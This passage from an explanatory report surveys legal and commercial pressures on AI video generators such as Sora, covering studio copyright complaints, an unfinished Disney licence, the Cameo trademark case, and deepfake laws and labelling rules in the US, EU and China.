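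CODA asked OpenAI to respond sincerely to complaints about Sora's videos and to stop training on CODA members' work without permission. CODA's legal argument about training is less certain, because Japanese copyright law has an exception for data analysis and similar uses not intended for enjoying the work itself. CODA wrote only that copying during training "may" infringe when a model reproduces specific works.

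OpenAI changed its policy even though no court had ruled the original one illegal. It had reason to avoid a long lawsuit and also wanted the studios as partners.

### Disney's unfinished agreement

In December 2025 Disney announced a three-year licence that would let Sora users make short videos featuring any of more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. The licence also covered costumes, vehicles and famous settings, as well as still images made in ChatGPT. Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, receive warrants to buy more shares later, and use OpenAI's models in its own products.

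The licence covered only "animated, masked and creature characters" and excluded actors' faces and voices. Sora could therefore show Darth Vader, whose mask hides the actor. Disney owns the copyright in its films, but an actor's likeness involves separate rights, and the exclusion avoided another dispute like the one OpenAI had just had with Cranston and his union.

Both OpenAI and Disney stood to gain from a deal. Users wanted famous characters, which OpenAI's filters had been blocking since October. A licence would have let the company bring some of them back legally and given people a reason to return to an app whose downloads were falling. Disney would have been paid for the use of its characters and could have shown selected fan videos on its streaming service, according to *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*. It also obtained rules against showing its characters with drugs, alcohol or sex,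 or in scenes with another company's characters. A successful lawsuit might have stopped the videos without giving Disney any of this.

A paid licence could also have helped Disney against AI companies that had not paid. When American judges decide whether an unlicensed copy is "fair use", they consider harm to the market for the original, which can include a market for licences. An agreement with OpenAI would have been evidence of such a market.

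It would not have solved Sora's money problem. OpenAI would have owed Disney a fee, at an undisclosed rate, for clips that it was often giving away. Disney's planned investment was in OpenAI as a whole, but even if all of it had gone to Sora, it would have lasted less than four months at Forbes' estimated cost per clip and the volume Sahai reported:

$1 billion ÷ (7 million clips a day × $1.30) ≈ 110 days

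*Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* reports that Disney "bought" its stake, but also that the deal still needed more negotiation and board approval. The companies never completed it, and the plan ended when OpenAI closed Sora. Nobody knows whether licensed characters would have brought users back, or whether the filters could have blocked videos of Mickey Mouse with alcohol.

### The dispute over a name, and the undecided cases

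Cameo, the celebrity-video company, sued OpenAI on 28 October 2025 for using the name "Cameo". It accused OpenAI of "disregard for the obvious confusion it would create", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued By Cameo Over Claims Sora Infringes on Trademarks* (2025). Both companies offered videos with celebrities' faces, but only Cameo's came from the celebrities themselves.

Judge Eumi K. Lee temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name "Cameo" on 21 November. On 14 February 2026 she extended the ban for the rest of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI replied that nobody could claim exclusive ownership of the word, according to Engadget's *Federal court rules that OpenAI must stop using the term 'Cameo'*. It appealed, but dropped the appeal in April because it had shut Sora down, according to Bloomberg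 Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of 'Cameo' Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026).

Neither order was a final judgment. Judge Lee found only that Cameo was likely to win. The orders concerned the feature's name and did not affect how OpenAI handled people's faces. Users had the same consent settings for a "character" as for a "cameo".

Courts have given much less guidance on the harder questions of whether a Sora video infringes copyright or unlawfully uses someone's likeness. No final judgment on either question is known as of early December 2026. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese company MiniMax over its video generator, Hailuo, but a complaint shows only what the studios allege.

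Individuals have sued xAI over Grok's sexualised images, arguing that the company should be liable for the pictures its product made (Masnick, 2026, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*). xAI, in turn, has sued a user. Police have also arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. Older criminal laws can therefore apply to some users, but how much responsibility the developer bears remains unsettled.

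### The American duty to remove intimate images

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply with the removal requirement.

A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image or video within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, so the victim doesn't have to report each one. People can make a request without an account on the platform. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces these duties, and each violation can cost a company $53,088.

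The duty applies to sites and apps that mainly host material from users, such as social networks and video services. It would probably have covered Sora's app, which had a public feed, but the app closed 23 days before enforcement began. The duty might not cover a generator that only produces files for its user.

In May, the FTC reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the duty. A week later, FTC officials warned 12 "nudify" services, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes, that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. Under this part of the act, the agency could penalise them for failing to offer a removal process, but not simply for making the images.

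The victim still has to find the video and report it. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) says she should complain to the agency only if the platform hasn't acted after 48 hours. A clip can reach many people in that time, and a cropped or edited copy may no longer be identical to the original.

The act also would not help Ana, the hypothetical teacher whose friend made a video of her confessing to selling exam answers. She could lose her job over the video, but it isn't intimate.

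### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill, a proposed American law, would cover Ana's case. It would create a federal right to one's voice and likeness, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Platforms would have to remove AI imitations that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026.

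OpenAI had announced its support for the proposed law in October 2025, together with the actors' union and talent agencies, according to NPR. The company already required consent from living people in Sora, so the law would have held less strict competitors to a similar standard.

The bill then stalled on 30 September 2026, when Senator Ted Cruz blocked fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn's attempt to pass it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn was presumably seeking unanimous consent, since one senator's objection was enough to stop her, so an ordinary vote remained possible. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

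### Europe's ban on "nudification"

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has prohibited certain AI systems that make sexual fakes of real people or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers agreed on the ban after worldwide outrage over Grok's images, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

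The ban is broader than its nickname suggests, because it can apply to a general video generator as well as a dedicated "nudify" app. According to the text quoted by Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a developer breaks the rule on sexual fakes of adults if its product makes realistic images, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent, and one of two conditions holds:

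- The developer intended the product to do this.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such results without significant technical changes, and the developer lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse.

A company must therefore have working safeguards before it offers a product in Europe, and must improve them whenever people find gaps. The person shown must have consented to that specific use. A user's promise that a friend agreed, which OpenAI accepted for photographs in March 2026, would not prove that consent.

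In April, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that a broad ban could harm open-source AI. It wanted lawmakers to exempt invented people and to ban only systems that had neither adequate safeguards nor a way to correct misuse. The final law's rule on adults covers only identifiable people, but developers are expected both to prevent misuse and to correct it.

The rules will be difficult to apply to downloadable models. If a model makes sexual fakes as soon as someone installs it, the developer could be liable. If users first have to train it on new examples, regulators will have to decide whether that training is a "significant" change. An adapter, the add-on file that such training can produce, takes skill to create but very little to install, so the answer may depend on whether regulators consider the person who made the adapter or the person who downloaded it.

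The ban may also fail to cover the pictures that helped prompt it. Many Grok users made images of people in bikinis without their consent. Such an image can be humiliating, but authorities could decide that it shows neither intimate parts nor explicit sexual activity.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The percentage matters more for companies with revenue above €500 million:

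€35 million ÷ 0.07 = €500 million

For small companies the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with revenue of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000. Regulators have been able to enforce the ban for only a few days, so there is no record yet of how they will judge "adequate" safeguards.

Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to stop it. Technology writer Masnick strongly condemns Grok's images, but argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) that the law is far too broad and probably violates the constitutional right to free speech. If the court agrees, other states will need to write narrower laws.

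### Labels in Europe and China

The EU's labelling rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), AI-generated material must carry machine-readable marks, and deepfakes must be labelled as deepfakes. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code explaining how to comply.

Developers of new AI systems in the European market had to add machine-readable marks from August, while those with systems already on the market by then had until 2 December. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes this extension as a general delay. The Commission had proposed extending the deadline to February 2027. OpenAI closed Sora's developer interface on 24 September, before the extension ran out.

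The developer has to build the marking into the product, so the duty applies before anyone has suffered harm. Under the AI Act, whoever uses the system to make a deepfake must label it, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. An advertising agency would have to label a realistic fake of a real person, but Ana's friend Ben, who was making a joke, probably would not.

China introduced similar duties earlier, through its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, a month before Sora 2 appeared. Video services must put a visible notice on the opening frame and near the player, and record information about the file's origin in its metadata. Users can request a copy without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

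The Chinese rules also require platforms to check uploaded files for that metadata and, if they find it, tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must label the video as suspected AI material. These requirements address a problem reporters found with Sora, when eight platforms removed its metadata. A determined person can still remove both kinds of label.

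| Rule | Duty | In force | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | 19 May 2026 | After publication and a report |
| US NO FAKES bill | Remove unlicensed imitations of a person | Not law | Mainly after publication |
| EU nudification ban | Prevent sexual fakes of real people; correct misuse | 2 December 2026 | Before launch and afterwards |
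| EU machine-readable marks | Mark generated material | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems | Before launch |
| EU deepfake labels | Tell viewers that the material is fake | 2 August 2026 | When someone publishes a deepfake |
| China's labelling measures | Add visible labels and metadata; check uploads | 1 September 2025 | Before launch and on upload |

### Do these pressures protect people without lawyers?

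Outside pressure has a clear advantage over voluntary system cards because somebody other than the developer can insist on a change. OpenAI did not address copyright in its Sora 2 card, but revised its policy within three days when copyright owners objected. The company could decide for itself whether a filter that caught 95% of violent videos was good enough, but not whether to keep the name "cameo".

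Voluntary testing can nevertheless lead to changes before anyone is hurt, which complaints can't. For example, the limits on uploaded photographs that followed the 2024 red teaming protected private individuals as well as celebrities. But OpenAI later relaxed those limits, as it was free to do.

Companies, a famous family and an actor backed by a union obtained most of the fastest changes to Sora. Campaigners who reported school-shooting videos made from teenage accounts did not get a comparable public agreement. The difference is partly technical, since filters recognise famous people more easily, but studios can also threaten expensive lawsuits, which most private people can't do.

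The newer laws weaken the objection that outside pressure mainly helps the powerful. Victims of intimate fakes can use the American removal process without hiring a lawyer, and European developers must take precautions even if no victim complains. Organised groups can also win protection for others. When the actors' union and a talent agency helped persuade Meta to withdraw its Instagram feature, every adult with a public account benefited.

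Private people still have few quick remedies against fakes that are damaging but not sexual. The NO FAKES bill would give Ana much the same right as a film star, but unlike the star, she would have no agency to enforce it for her. She would have to find the video and demand its removal herself, and perhaps pay for a lawsuit if the platform refused.
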